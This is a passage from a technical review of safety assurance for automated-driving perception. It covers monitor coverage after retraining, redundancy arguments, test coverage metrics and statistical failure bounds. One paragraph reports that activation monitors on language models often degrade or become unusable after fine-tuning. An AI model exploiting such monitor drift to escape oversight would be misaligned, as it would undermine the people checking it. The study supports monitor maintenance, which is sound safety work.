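|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0.9 + 8.0 = 8.9 | 91.1% |
| After retraining | 10 | 12 | 22 | 0.1 + 9.6 = 9.7 | 55.9% |

The module itself now makes 78% fewer hazardous errors, but more errors get past the monitor than before. Applying the monitor's old miss rate of 8.9% to the 22 remaining errors would give about 2 uncaught errors, a fifth of the true number.

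The car became less safe because of the two additional errors of kind B, not because coverage fell. If kind B had stayed at 10 errors, coverage would still have dropped to 59.5%, but uncaught errors would have fallen to 8.1. Engineers comparing two versions should therefore look at the number of uncaught errors, which Guerin and colleagues call the residual hazard, rather than at coverage.

Retraining on the monitor's alarms makes such a shift more likely, because nearly all the new training examples are of kind A.

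Engineers can still multiply if they do it separately for each kind of error, as the table does. This works only if they know all the kinds, the monitor catches every error within a kind about equally well, and retraining does not change the values of c_k.

### A safer controller in a less safe car

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in the CARLA simulator. Their controller was a single neural network that drove the car end to end, with no separate perception module. They trained it by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) and saved it at five stages, C1 to C5.

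The safety monitor used lidar, which the controller did not use, and contained no machine learning. It detected objects in the lidar data, compared two successive measurements to estimate how fast the car was approaching them, and triggered emergency braking if the remaining distance was too short.

Each controller drove 150 trips at four levels of traffic, with four random variations of each, for a total of 2,400 scenarios. Normal traffic was 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles in the town. The other three levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

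To measure coverage, the researchers had to know which crashes would have happened without the monitor. They proceeded in three steps:

1. The controller drove each scenario without the monitor until it crashed or arrived, and the software recorded all its actions.
2. The software replayed the recorded actions with the monitor switched on but unable to brake, and logged its alarms.
3. Two seconds before a recorded crash, the software gave the monitor control of the brakes.

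If the monitor had been able to brake earlier, a false alarm could have slowed the car so much that it never met the hazard. Coverage is the share of recorded crashes that the monitor prevented. Each table cell gives crashes per kilometre without the monitor, then with it, and coverage in brackets.

| Traffic | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.95 → 0.228 (76%) | 0.50 → 0.120 (76%) | 0.66 → 0.205 (69%) | 0.54 → 0.151 (72%) | 0.29 → 0.125 (57%) |
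| More pedestrians | 0.95 → 0.257 (73%) | 0.48 → 0.130 (73%) | 0.68 → 0.204 (70%) | 0.64 → 0.218 (66%) | 0.32 → 0.147 (54%) |
| More vehicles | 0.96 → 0.278 (71%) | 0.69 → 0.173 (75%) | 0.76 → 0.220 (71%) | 0.79 → 0.213 (73%) | 0.51 → 0.204 (60%) |
| More of both | 0.97 → 0.262 (73%) | 0.74 → 0.192 (74%) | 0.79 → 0.237 (70%) | 0.80 → 0.240 (70%) | 0.55 → 0.220 (60%) |

The monitor made every controller safer, but it changed which one was safest. C5 was the safest without the monitor, crashing 26% to 42% less often than C2, depending on the traffic. When both had the monitor, C5 crashed 4% to 18% more often than C2. C3 and C4 also switched order when there were more pedestrians.

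If engineers had measured coverage on C2 and applied it to C5, they would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four traffic levels. The actual figure was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

The drop in coverage is too large to be due to chance. Each traffic level had 600 runs per controller, and even if only 200 of them had ended in a crash, a coverage of 57% would have a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. The reversal in normal traffic is less certain, because the crash rates with the monitor were calculated by multiplying rounded figures, and the difference between 0.120 and 0.125 is within the rounding error. The differences at the other three traffic levels exceed the rounding error.

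Comparing C5 only with the previous version, C4, would not have revealed the problem, because C5 was safer than C4 at every traffic level, with and without the monitor. C2, three stages earlier, was the only version safer than C5.

The experimental setup was very different from a real car. The controller was immature, and without the monitor even C5 crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres in normal traffic. A mature system makes far fewer errors, and they may be of different kinds. The five stages also come from a single course of training, so the study cannot show how often such reversals happen. Terrosi and colleagues present the experiment as proof that reversals can happen, and do not claim that their figures apply to real vehicles.

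The study also leaves out harm from false alarms. The monitor raised one in 0.4% to 1% of time steps, or one every 10 to 25 seconds on average at ten steps a second. In real traffic, a car that braked this often would risk being hit from behind. Terrosi and colleagues point out that retraining could also add to this risk if the controller learned bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but that made the monitor brake.

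No one seems to have published a replication of the experiment, either with a mature driving system or with a separate perception module. We therefore have to judge how common the effect is from studies of its components.

### New errors and outdated monitors

One component is how often retraining introduces new errors. Researchers on image classification call an image that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) measures their share of all N test images:

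NFR = (number of negative flips) / N.

The retrained network's error rate is the old network's error rate plus the negative flips (images that only the old network gets right) minus the positive flips (images that only the new network gets right). If retraining lowers the error rate from 5% to 4%, with 2.5% positive flips and 1.5% negative flips, more than a third of the retrained network's errors are new, and the old coverage figure doesn't include any of them.

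*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) notes that this can happen even when both networks learn from the same data and differ only in architecture. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), in extreme cases negative flips include images on which confidence is high. A monitor that relies on low confidence would miss those.

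Retraining can also change the values of c_k if the monitor reads the network's activations. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested many combinations of a monitor and an update on language models. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, caused a large drop in the monitor's performance in 43% to 54% of the combinations and made about one monitor in seven unusable. Quantization, which stores the network's weights with less precision, made no monitor unusable in 840 combinations.

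The activations usually still contained the information the monitors needed, but in a changed form. The paper therefore recommends rechecking the monitor after any training update, and realigning it with the new activations before collecting new labels. Some of the damage probably arose because the fine-tuning involved personal data in text, which the monitors were meant to detect. An update to a driving network might do more or less damage, but the study gives no figure for this.

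Rebuilding a monitor takes little computing time. *Into the Unknown* (2020) retrains the monitor whenever it retrains the network. On a set of German traffic signs, retraining took 194 seconds for the monitor and 228 seconds for the network. On a set of small photographs, retraining the monitor took 41 minutes. Measuring the rebuilt monitor's coverage takes much longer, because a better network makes fewer errors on which to measure it.

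A monitor can also become outdated when the vehicle changes. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) studies a shield, a component that overrides a learned controller's unsafe commands. With an outdated shield, collisions occurred, mainly when the braking force was low and the mass was high. Updating the shield's parameters eliminated the collisions. Engineers could make this repair directly because the shield's assumptions about the vehicle were explicit parameters, which a monitor trained on the old network's errors does not have.

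Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must assess the module and the monitor together after every change to the learned component. A practical first step is to run the old and new versions on the same scenarios, pick out the negative flips (those in which only the new version fails), and check how many of these failures the monitor catches. In the invented example, this would reveal at least two new errors of kind B per million kilometres, most of which the monitor misses.

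### Why the two rates are not independent

Reliability engineers knew about this problem before cars used neural networks. In *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Strigini (2010) analysed systems in which one component does the work and a checker looks for its errors. They argue that one cannot define the checker's coverage without specifying the component it checks, or at least a distribution of such components.

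For a scene x, let θ(x) be the probability that the module fails and C(x) the probability that the monitor catches the failure. If θ̄ and C̄ are their averages over all scenes, weighted by how often each scene occurs, then

P(uncaught failure) = θ̄ · (1 − C̄) − Cov(θ, C).

The covariance Cov(θ, C) is negative if the module tends to fail in the scenes where the monitor is weak. The simple product is then too optimistic. For example, suppose that 90% of scenes are clear and 10% foggy:

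| | Clear | Foggy | Average over scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module fails | 0.1% | 1% | 0.19% |
| Monitor catches the failure | 99% | 50% | 94.1% |

The product gives 0.0019 × 0.059, or about 11 uncaught failures per 100,000 scenes. The correct number is 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or about 51. Most failures happen in fog, where the monitor misses half of them, so it catches only 73% of failures overall. Engineers who measure coverage separately for each type of weather can easily make this mistake by weighting the results by how often each type occurs. The correct weight is the share of the module's failures that happen in each type of weather.

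If the module failed mostly where the monitor was strong, the covariance would be positive and the product too pessimistic. Since the sign of the covariance is generally unknown, Popov and Strigini conclude that the product is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

They also identify the only improvements guaranteed in advance to make the whole system safer. The new version must succeed in some situations where the old one failed and must not fail in any where the old one succeeded. In work on neural networks, a new failure of this kind is called a negative flip, and retraining rarely avoids them all.

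Coverage measured in the laboratory sometimes holds in normal use. Popov and Strigini give the example of a computer exposed to cosmic radiation. Engineers can test it with stronger radiation of the same composition, which produces more faults but in the same mix, so the measured coverage should also apply in normal use. They see no similar argument for design faults, because the faults researchers insert may have nothing in common with the real ones. In principle, the true coverage could then be anything from 0 to 100%, and even a ranking of several products could be wrong.

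This is a serious concern for perception monitors because researchers often test them with artificial fog, noise or deliberately faulty networks. In the aircraft landing study by Dario and colleagues, for example, the monitors ranked differently on ordinary images than on artificially damaged ones, so a test on one set alone would have given the wrong ranking for the other.

### When a conservative bound survives

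Multiplication is valid if engineers replace the monitor's coverage with a different quantity. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex channel that sometimes fails and a second one so simple that it may have no design faults at all. Let q be the probability that the second channel has at least one fault that matters. For a system with a monitor, the argument has four steps:

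1. A hazardous error goes uncaught only if the main channel fails and the monitor misses it.
2. A monitor without faults misses nothing, so it must have a fault.
3. In the worst case, a monitor with a fault misses every error.
4. Whether the monitor has a fault is a fixed fact about it, so it does not depend on whether the main channel fails in this particular scene.

It follows that

rate of uncaught errors ≤ M + λ · q,

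where M is the rate of failures from mechanisms that both share, such as a common sensor. With λ = 100 per million kilometres, q = 0.001 and M = 0.5, the bound is 0.6. If retraining lowers λ to 22, the bound falls to about 0.52, whatever kinds of error remain. The mix no longer matters, because a monitor without faults catches all of them.

A perception monitor can hardly meet this condition. Littlewood and Rushby explain that perfection is the wrong concept for the link between a monitored property and the event it stands for, because that link depends on sensors and works better in some situations than in others. They illustrate this with a 1997 American Airlines flight whose monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, but the monitor, working as specified, inferred that a data bus had failed. The automatic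 reset then blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover.

In a car, engineers might prove that a small program always brakes when the lidar reports an object within the stopping distance, but they cannot prove that the lidar reports every pedestrian. The monitor in the study by Terrosi and colleagues had an equally simple task and still failed to prevent 24% to 46% of the crashes. The bound is therefore useful for checks that barely depend on perception, such as a speed limit in the operational design domain (ODD). *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, but a monitor that misses a quarter of the hazards is not close to quasi-perfect either.

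M and mistakes in the requirements, including those in a shared specification, also limit the bound. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 1 in 100,000 as a plausible, conservative probability of failure from common causes when two channels can each bring a system to a safe state. In their example, this probability makes up half of the total, so a better second channel could at most halve that total.

### Different sensors, data and teams

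The usual remedy is to make the two channels as different as possible, so that they rarely fail together. Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, splits perception into a camera subsystem and a radar and lidar subsystem. It multiplies the two subsystems' probabilities of missing a critical object to get the probability for the whole system. On this basis, Mobileye's *True Redundancy* states that tens of thousands of hours of data are enough to validate each subsystem, while a system that merges the sensor data first would need hundreds of millions. Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy* extends the claim to later updates of each subsystem.

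*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) contains a more careful version of the argument. Its starting point is that direct testing would take more than a billion hours, as much as 3.3 million cars drive in a year. It doesn't require complete independence, only that

P(both miss) ≤ κ · P(first misses) · P(second misses)

for some constant κ. If each subsystem dangerously misses an object once in 30,000 hours and κ is 1, both do so about once in 900 million hours. With κ = 100, it happens once in 9 million hours.

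The saving therefore depends on κ, which engineers cannot measure by testing the subsystems separately. To rule out a κ of 100 with 95% confidence, they would need about 27 million hours of driving with both subsystems running and no shared miss. The paper argues that κ is small because some pairs of sensors make uncorrelated errors. That is plausible for some causes, such as darkness, which hampers a camera but not lidar. But a child behind a parked van is hidden from both, and a distant pedestrian produces few pixels and few lidar points.

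The evidence for networks that process the same images is discouraging. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated* (2021) combined up to five networks and varied their training data, architecture and initial weights. Their joint performance was still far below what independent failures would have allowed. Training could reduce the average correlation of their errors to zero, but it made each network less accurate. *Crafting ML components in safety critical systems* (Bondavalli, 2024) reports on two image classifiers that were built on different networks and could reject uncertain inputs. They gave wrong answers on 5.1% and 5.6% of the images. They were both wrong on about 4% of the images, whereas independent errors would have coincided on 0.3%, which gives a κ of about 14. The figures are averages over three data sets unrelated to driving, and differences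 in difficulty between the sets may account for part of the overlap.

Littlewood and Rushby recount experiments in which programs written by different teams failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some tasks are difficult for everyone, so when one program fails, the other is more likely to fail too. Using diverse programs still improved reliability considerably on average, and Airbus flight control systems, which use such diversity, had accumulated massive flying experience with apparently no critical failures by 2012. Engineers therefore have good reason to expect fewer accidents with diverse programs, but they can't infer the size of the reduction from diversity itself.

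Repeated updates can also reduce the diversity between the monitor and the system it watches. Popov and Littlewood, in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, examine how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may leave the versions more alike. Something similar could happen if engineers retrain a camera network and a learned lidar monitor on the same failures, or if they use lidar to label the camera images. With lidar labels, the camera network would learn to treat objects that the lidar misses as empty road.

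Complete separation also causes more false alarms, because the monitor cannot use anything the main system knows. A lidar check, for instance, cannot easily tell whether an object is in the car's own lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) proves that a safety layer for obstacle detection can use the lane detected by a neural network without weakening its guarantee, provided that lane detection is independent of the obstacle detection being monitored. The proof treats a lane error as a separate failure outside the guarantee, because the car needs correct lanes to drive safely in any case. However, many perception modules compute lanes and obstacles from the same camera image, often with a shared network, so a patch of glare could make them miss both a pedestrian and the lane that the monitor relies on.

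## What test coverage can and cannot show

Test coverage is the percentage of items on a list, written beforehand by engineers, that the tests exercise. The items can be neurons, traffic situations or combinations of conditions. A monitor's detection coverage, by contrast, depends on the network being monitored. High test coverage is reassuring only if tests with higher coverage also find more of the detector's faults, and the evidence for this varies by type of list.

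### Pairs and triples of conditions

The five factors in the pedestrian example have 1,440 combinations, but 20 factors with three values each would have about 3.5 billion. Engineers can shorten the list by counting only the combinations of k factors at a time. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines this k-way coverage as

coverage = (k-way combinations that appear in the tests) / (all valid k-way combinations).

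For k = 2, the pedestrian example has 191 pairs of values, such as fog with dark clothing. Each test covers ten of them, because five factors form ten pairs. Weather and distance alone have 5 × 6 = 30 pairs. A test can contain only one of these, so covering all pairs takes at least 30 tests. Thirty are enough, and they run in 15 minutes instead of twelve hours. For triples, weather, light and distance have 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 combinations, so covering them all takes at least 120 tests.

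At 100% pair coverage, any failure that two listed values always cause together has occurred in at least one test. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) repeats the usual argument for stopping at small k, that interactions between a few parameters cause most software failures. This observation comes from conventional software and may not hold for neural networks.

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, adapted the idea to perception by adding weights, so that important combinations need more tests. For each feasible combination c of k values, let n_c be the number of tests that contain it and w_c the number required. Then

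k-projection coverage = Σ min(n_c, w_c) / Σ w_c.

The required number is the product of the weights of the individual values. If an unlit night has weight 3 and dark clothing weight 2, the pair needs six tests, and a seventh adds nothing to the coverage. For 20 conditions with three values each and all weights equal to 1, the list has 1,710 pairs or 30,780 triples. (The paper prints 10,260 triples, apparently by mistake.)

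In a demonstration with six road conditions, Cheng and colleagues started with five images and generated six more. Together, the eleven images covered all 69 feasible pairs. The 70th pair was impossible because a car cannot drive in the second lane of a one-lane road. The demonstration shows that software can fill gaps in a test set automatically, but it does not measure how many detector faults the images reveal.

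### What a covered pair can hide

Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian only when the pedestrian is 40 metres away, partly hidden and wearing dark clothes on an unlit night, whatever the weather. Five of the 1,440 combinations meet all four conditions. If the choice of tests is independent of this fault, 30 tests have at most a 10% chance of including one of the five, and 120 tests at most 42%. The tests can therefore cover every pair or triple of the four conditions without combining all four. Covering every combination of four factors takes at least 480 tests.

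Bernhard found failures of this kind in the left-turn scenario. Besides the 80 failures at dusk, the evolutionary search found eleven others, all of which combined thick fog, a slow pedestrian, one of three pedestrian models and a stumbling or crouching gait.

Even a test of all 1,440 combinations includes only one scene for each. If the detector fails in a fifth of the scenes that share a combination, a single test of that combination passes 80% of the time. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) notes that engineers also have to divide continuous factors into a finite set of values before they can count combinations. Bernhard's pairwise tests used sun heights 10 degrees apart, so at most one height could fall in the narrow band just above the horizon where the street was dark.

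Bernhard also measured the pair coverage of all six search strategies. The ranges are for the eight scenarios.

| Strategy | Pair coverage of the tests | Failures in 8,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 100% | 9 |
| Random | 79% | 13 |
| Neural-network regression | 67–73% | 339 |
| Gaussian-process regression | 65–69% | 234 |
| Linear regression | 65–68% | 193 |
| Evolutionary | 54–59% | 298 |

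The strategy with full coverage found the fewest failures, so pair coverage was a poor predictor of how many failures a test set would contain. Coverage still has some value, because the steered searches stayed near failures they had already found and often repeated them.

Coverage was more informative when Bernhard calculated it for the failures alone. In the left-turn scenario, the evolutionary search found 2.4 times as many failures as the neural-network search, but its failures contained only 1.3 times as many pairs (7.3% of all pairs, compared with 5.7%). Calculating coverage this way makes it easier to recognise when most of the failures in a long list have the same cause.

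### Neurons and surprise

Engineers can also count what happens inside the network. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, which *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes as the counterpart of statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests have run. For a threshold t,

neuron coverage = (neurons with an output above t in at least one test) / (all neurons).

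At 100% neuron coverage, every neuron has been active at least once. Two images could achieve this in a layer of forty neurons if each activated the neurons that the other did not, but they would produce only two of the layer's many on-off patterns. A neuron that responds to reflective strips might also become active for a road sign, so a test set could reach full coverage without showing a pedestrian in reflective clothing. Coverage percentages are also hard to compare between networks. In *DeepXplore*, the same 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

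Later versions of neuron coverage divide each neuron's output range into sections and count the sections reached, or count outputs beyond the range seen in training. Cheng and colleagues doubted in 2018 that such criteria would bring direct benefits, because developers cannot prescribe what an individual neuron means.

Experiments have mostly supported that doubt. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) compared networks retrained on two types of generated examples, one designed to increase neuron coverage, and found no significant difference in quality. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Harel-Canada and colleagues in which raising neuron coverage produced less natural images and could even coincide with finding fewer faults.

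Kim and colleagues examine a newer criterion, NLC, which its inventors presented in 2023 as an improvement on earlier criteria. NLC measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. It has no upper limit, so testers cannot aim for 100% coverage. Adding tests can also lower it. If a neuron's outputs in two tests are +10 and −10, their variance is 100, but two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5.

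The inventors' remedy was to ignore tests that lower the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. The value is 62.5 when the tests start with ±5 and 100 when they start with ±10. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest value was up to 10.42% below the highest.

Surprise adequacy asks how far a test lies from the training data, as the network represents them. One version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the normal spread of the activations. If a(x) is the list of activations for image x, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the activations in training, the surprise is

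s(x) = √( (a(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a(x) − μ) ).

To turn this into a coverage measure, engineers set a lower and an upper limit, divide the range between them into equal buckets and calculate the percentage that contain at least one test. At 100% coverage, the tests range from very familiar images to images as strange as the upper limit allows. Coverage depends on the upper limit they choose. Tests spread evenly from 0 to 6 cover all the buckets if the limit is 6, but only 60% of them if it is 10.

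Surprise is also close to what many out-of-distribution monitors measure, and it is an equally unreliable sign of errors. According to Kim and colleagues, researchers have tested surprise adequacy and most other network criteria on adversarial examples, which are images altered to deceive a network. A detector that overlooks people in dark coats has a different kind of fault. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing criteria on real faults, but note that no comprehensive collection of such faults exists. Zheng and colleagues regard accuracy, input diversity and neural coverage as limited evidence about the safety of the whole system.

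### Scenes and traffic rules

A list of traffic situations is easier to interpret than a list of neurons. Zheng and colleagues use "symbolic world model" to mean an explicit description of objects, their properties and their relations. One form is the scene graph, in which each object is a node and each relation, such as "behind" or "in the same lane", is a link between nodes. *S3C* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, 2024) converts sensor data into scene graphs and measures which spatial arrangements a data set covers.

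*STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) extends this to events over time. It starts from traffic rules of the form "if this situation arises, the car must do that" and lists the ways each situation can arise. For example, one rule applies when the car ends up behind another vehicle, in the same lane and too close. Beforehand, at least one of these three conditions must be false, which gives seven starting situations, four of them physically possible. 100% coverage means that the tests have produced every feasible starting situation for every listed rule, but it does not show whether the car then obeyed the rules.

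The list had 15 feasible items for eight rules and a relaxed version of one of them. In 80 simulations, *STADA* covered 12 items, or 80%. The best alternative, random traffic with ten times as many vehicles, covered 5. No method covered overtaking in the opposite lane, because the two driving agents under test would not do it. Coverage in a closed-loop test therefore depends partly on the car's behaviour.

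Saha and colleagues report coverage but not how many faults the extra situations revealed. They also ran every simulation on one map at noon in clear weather. A scene graph for "pedestrian behind a van" is the same in sunshine and fog, so tests can cover every such graph and still miss the conditions that matter most to a camera. To test the pedestrian detector, engineers would have to combine the graphs with the factors for weather, light and clothing.

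Two studies link scene-based measures to faults. *PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) reduces each sensor reading to the shape of the area that the vehicle could physically reach and counts the different shapes. In tests with two vehicles in two simulators, this coverage had a high positive correlation with the number of crashes found. *Towards Reliable AI* (Neelofar and Aleti, 2023) reports a strong correlation between its measures of test-set quality and the number of bugs detected in simulation. This evidence is better than the evidence for neuron coverage. However, larger test sets tend to have both higher coverage and more crashes, so these correlations are most convincing when the test sets are the same size. They also concern failures of the whole vehicle, which need not come from perception.

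### From failure-free tests to a failure rate

A coverage percentage cannot be converted into a probability of failure. Statistical testing estimates that probability directly by drawing test scenes at random from the conditions in which the car will operate.

Let p be the probability that the detector fails in a randomly drawn encounter with a pedestrian. The probability that n independent encounters all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose all n do pass. At 95% confidence, engineers can rule out every value of p for which this result would have had a probability below 5%. The largest value that remains satisfies

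(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is never greater than −p, it follows that

p ≤ 3/n.

After 3,000 failure-free tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is 0.001. If the true probability were higher, fewer than 5% of such test campaigns would end without a failure. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests, so engineers need about 4,700 tests in total to reach 0.001.

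One missed pedestrian in a thousand would be far too many. Bounding the failure rate at one in ten million takes 30 million tests without a failure. At half a minute each, the tests would take 28 years on one simulator but ten days on a thousand. Computing time is therefore less of an obstacle than meeting the two conditions the formula depends on.

The tests have to be independent. A car recording ten images a second collects 3,000 in five minutes, but those 3,000 count as a handful of encounters at most, because neighbouring images are nearly identical. Engineers who repair the detector also need a fresh sample before they can claim the bound, because they have adapted the detector to the original 3,000 tests.

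The scenes also have to occur in the tests in the same proportions as on the road. A test of all 1,440 combinations does not meet this condition because it gives every combination the same weight. If dusk with dark clothing makes up 5% of real encounters and the detector fails in a fifth of them, the failure probability on the road is at least 1%, however many rare combinations the detector passes.

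Scenes from a search for failures meet neither condition, since each choice depends on earlier results and the search favours bad scenes. Bernhard's random testing drew fog, sun height and the other variables evenly from their ranges rather than at their natural frequencies, so the 0.16% of runs that failed is also not the failure rate on the road. As future work, Bernhard proposes taking the frequencies from traffic data and adding up the probabilities of all failing scenes.

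A search that finds no failures does not give the 3/n bound, because it may have tested the wrong part of the space. Developers therefore need separate test sets for finding failures and for estimating their frequency. Heinzemann, an engineer at the car supplier Bosch, likewise concludes in the talk *Testing Deep Learning-based Visual Perception for Automated Driving* that perception networks need several diverse test sets, each with a specific purpose.

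### Importance sampling

Random draws from real traffic waste most tests on easy scenes. Importance sampling draws difficult scenes more often and corrects for this afterwards. Let p(x) be the probability of scene x on the road and q(x) its probability in the tests. Each failure then counts with the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

and the estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of all failed tests, divided by the number of tests. On average the estimate is correct, because a scene that appears fifty times too often counts for a fiftieth.

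Suppose 1% of encounters happen on unlit nights, and the detector fails in 2% of those encounters and in no others. The true failure probability is 0.0002. In 10,000 ordinary random tests, engineers would see two failures on average and could easily see none. If they draw half of the tests from unlit nights, they see about 100 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 100 × 0.02 / 10,000 = 0.0002, with a relative standard error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about 500,000 tests for the same precision.

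The 3/n bound also holds in a modified form. If no test fails and no weight exceeds W, the failure probability on the road is at most 3W/n. In the example, W is 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98, the weight of scenes other than unlit nights. After 3,000 failure-free tests, the overall bound is about 0.002, twice as high as with ordinary sampling. The bound for failures on unlit nights alone is 0.00002.

This remedy is only partial because engineers still have to know how often each condition occurs on the road. If they assume that unlit nights make up 1% of encounters when the true share is 3%, the estimate is a third of the true value. The test distribution can also undersample conditions that expose a weakness nobody suspected. Suppose fog makes up 10% of encounters but, on average, only one in 10,000 test scenes. Each foggy scene then has a weight of 1,000. Most campaigns of 10,000 tests include at most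 one foggy scene. If no foggy scene fails, the estimate does not reflect the problem at all, while a single failure adds ten percentage points.

Engineers can use a search for failures to help choose the test distribution. That distribution has to give every scene that can occur a nonzero probability, and engineers have to stop changing it before they draw new test scenes from it.

### Conditions that nobody listed

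All these calculations take the environment model as given, so they cannot show whether it omits a relevant factor. Suppose engineers have tested all 1,440 combinations and then add a factor for how the pedestrian moves, with the values "on foot", "in a wheelchair" and "pushing a bicycle". The list grows to 4,320 combinations, and coverage falls from 100% to 33%, although neither the tests nor the detector has changed.

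Experts who write such lists know they are unfinished, and Cheng and colleagues call the criteria experts may suggest "incomplete". Proma and Alexander (2023) give the example of a delivery robot that recognises two people but mistakes the pane of glass between them for a gap. Tests based on the robot's components may never include the glass, because nobody designed a component to handle it. Bernhard notes that a list also goes out of date as new road users, such as e-scooter riders, appear.

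Comparing the tests with recordings of real traffic reveals some of the gaps. If O is the set of k-way combinations in the recordings and T the set in the tests, the share of real combinations that the tests lack is

|O \ T| / |O|.

A value of 0 means that the tests include everything in the recordings, but only as far as the listed factors can describe it.

Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) made a similar comparison with scene graphs in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*. They wrote 18 patterns by hand, such as a car following another, and looked for them in 17,000 recorded scenes from American cities and 2,050 scenes of simulated traffic. One pattern, in which a car ahead changes lane at a junction, appeared in 8.2% of the recorded scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. A yes-or-no criterion would count this pattern as covered even though only about six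 simulated scenes contain it.

The 18 patterns accounted for only 62% of the road users in the graphs, so the list was incomplete. Mühlenstädt and Bause did not examine whether the gaps hide any faults. The recordings can have gaps too. *Towards Traffic Scene Description* (2021) shows a scene with a vehicle missing from the graph, probably because of a tracking error. If perception software produces the graphs, objects it misses on the road may also be missing from the list of things to test.

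The 3/n bound helps to estimate how much the environment model leaves out. Engineers can draw 3,000 encounters at random from real traffic and have people check whether the model could have generated each one. If it could have generated them all, conditions outside the model make up less than 0.1% of encounters, at 95% confidence. This estimate depends on the checkers noticing the conditions that affect the network. They would notice a wheelchair, but perhaps not an unusual colour of road marking.

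If the detector responds to simulated images as it does to real ones, the probability of failure on the road is at most the probability of failure within the model plus the share of road encounters that the model does not cover. Thirty million simulations without a failure could lower the bound on the first term to one in ten million, but the bound on the second would remain one in a thousand until people checked more recordings.

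## Statistical guarantees for monitors and for the combination

Randomly drawn tests can put an upper bound on how often a detector fails. Engineers who also want to rely on a monitor need a similar bound on how often the monitor misses a failure. Several such bounds exist, but each depends on an assumption about how closely conditions on the road resemble the data. Some such assumption is unavoidable because no monitor can learn to recognise every unusual input from familiar ones alone.

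### Why no monitor can recognise everything unusual

Most out-of-distribution monitors learn only from familiar images, because nobody can collect examples of everything else. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), examined when this can work. In their setting, familiar inputs come from a distribution D_in, which also supplies the training data. On the road, a share α of the inputs comes from another distribution, D_out, and the algorithm knows neither α nor D_out. It has to produce a rule h that accepts or rejects each input. Leaving aside errors in the class of familiar objects, the risk of the rule is

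R_α(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h),

where R_in is the share of familiar inputs that the rule rejects and R_out the share of unfamiliar inputs that it accepts. Detection is learnable for a set of pairs (D_in, D_out) if one algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible risk as the training data grow, at a rate that holds for every pair in the set and every α.

Overlap between the two distributions makes this impossible. Suppose wheelchair users are missing from the training data. Half of the images of them show only a distant dark silhouette, and so do 10% of the familiar images. Silhouettes from the two groups look the same, and all other images are easy to tell apart. If α is 5%, accepting silhouettes gives a risk of 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%, and rejecting them gives 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5%. If α is 40%, accepting them gives 20% and rejecting them gives 6%. The better rule depends on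 α, but an algorithm trained only on familiar images must produce the same rule whatever α is.

Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. A finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and a new input in a gap could be familiar or unfamiliar. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is unlearnable over the set of all non-overlapping pairs under three conditions: the rules have limited complexity (a finite VC dimension), at least one rule rejects each input, and there is no limit to how many inputs a rule can accept. For fully connected networks, detection over this set is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. This number is finite for a digital camera, but for a colour image of 1,280 by 720 pixels it has more than six million digits. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024)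 proves similar results for the AUROC, which doesn't depend on an alarm threshold, so tuning the threshold doesn't solve the problem.

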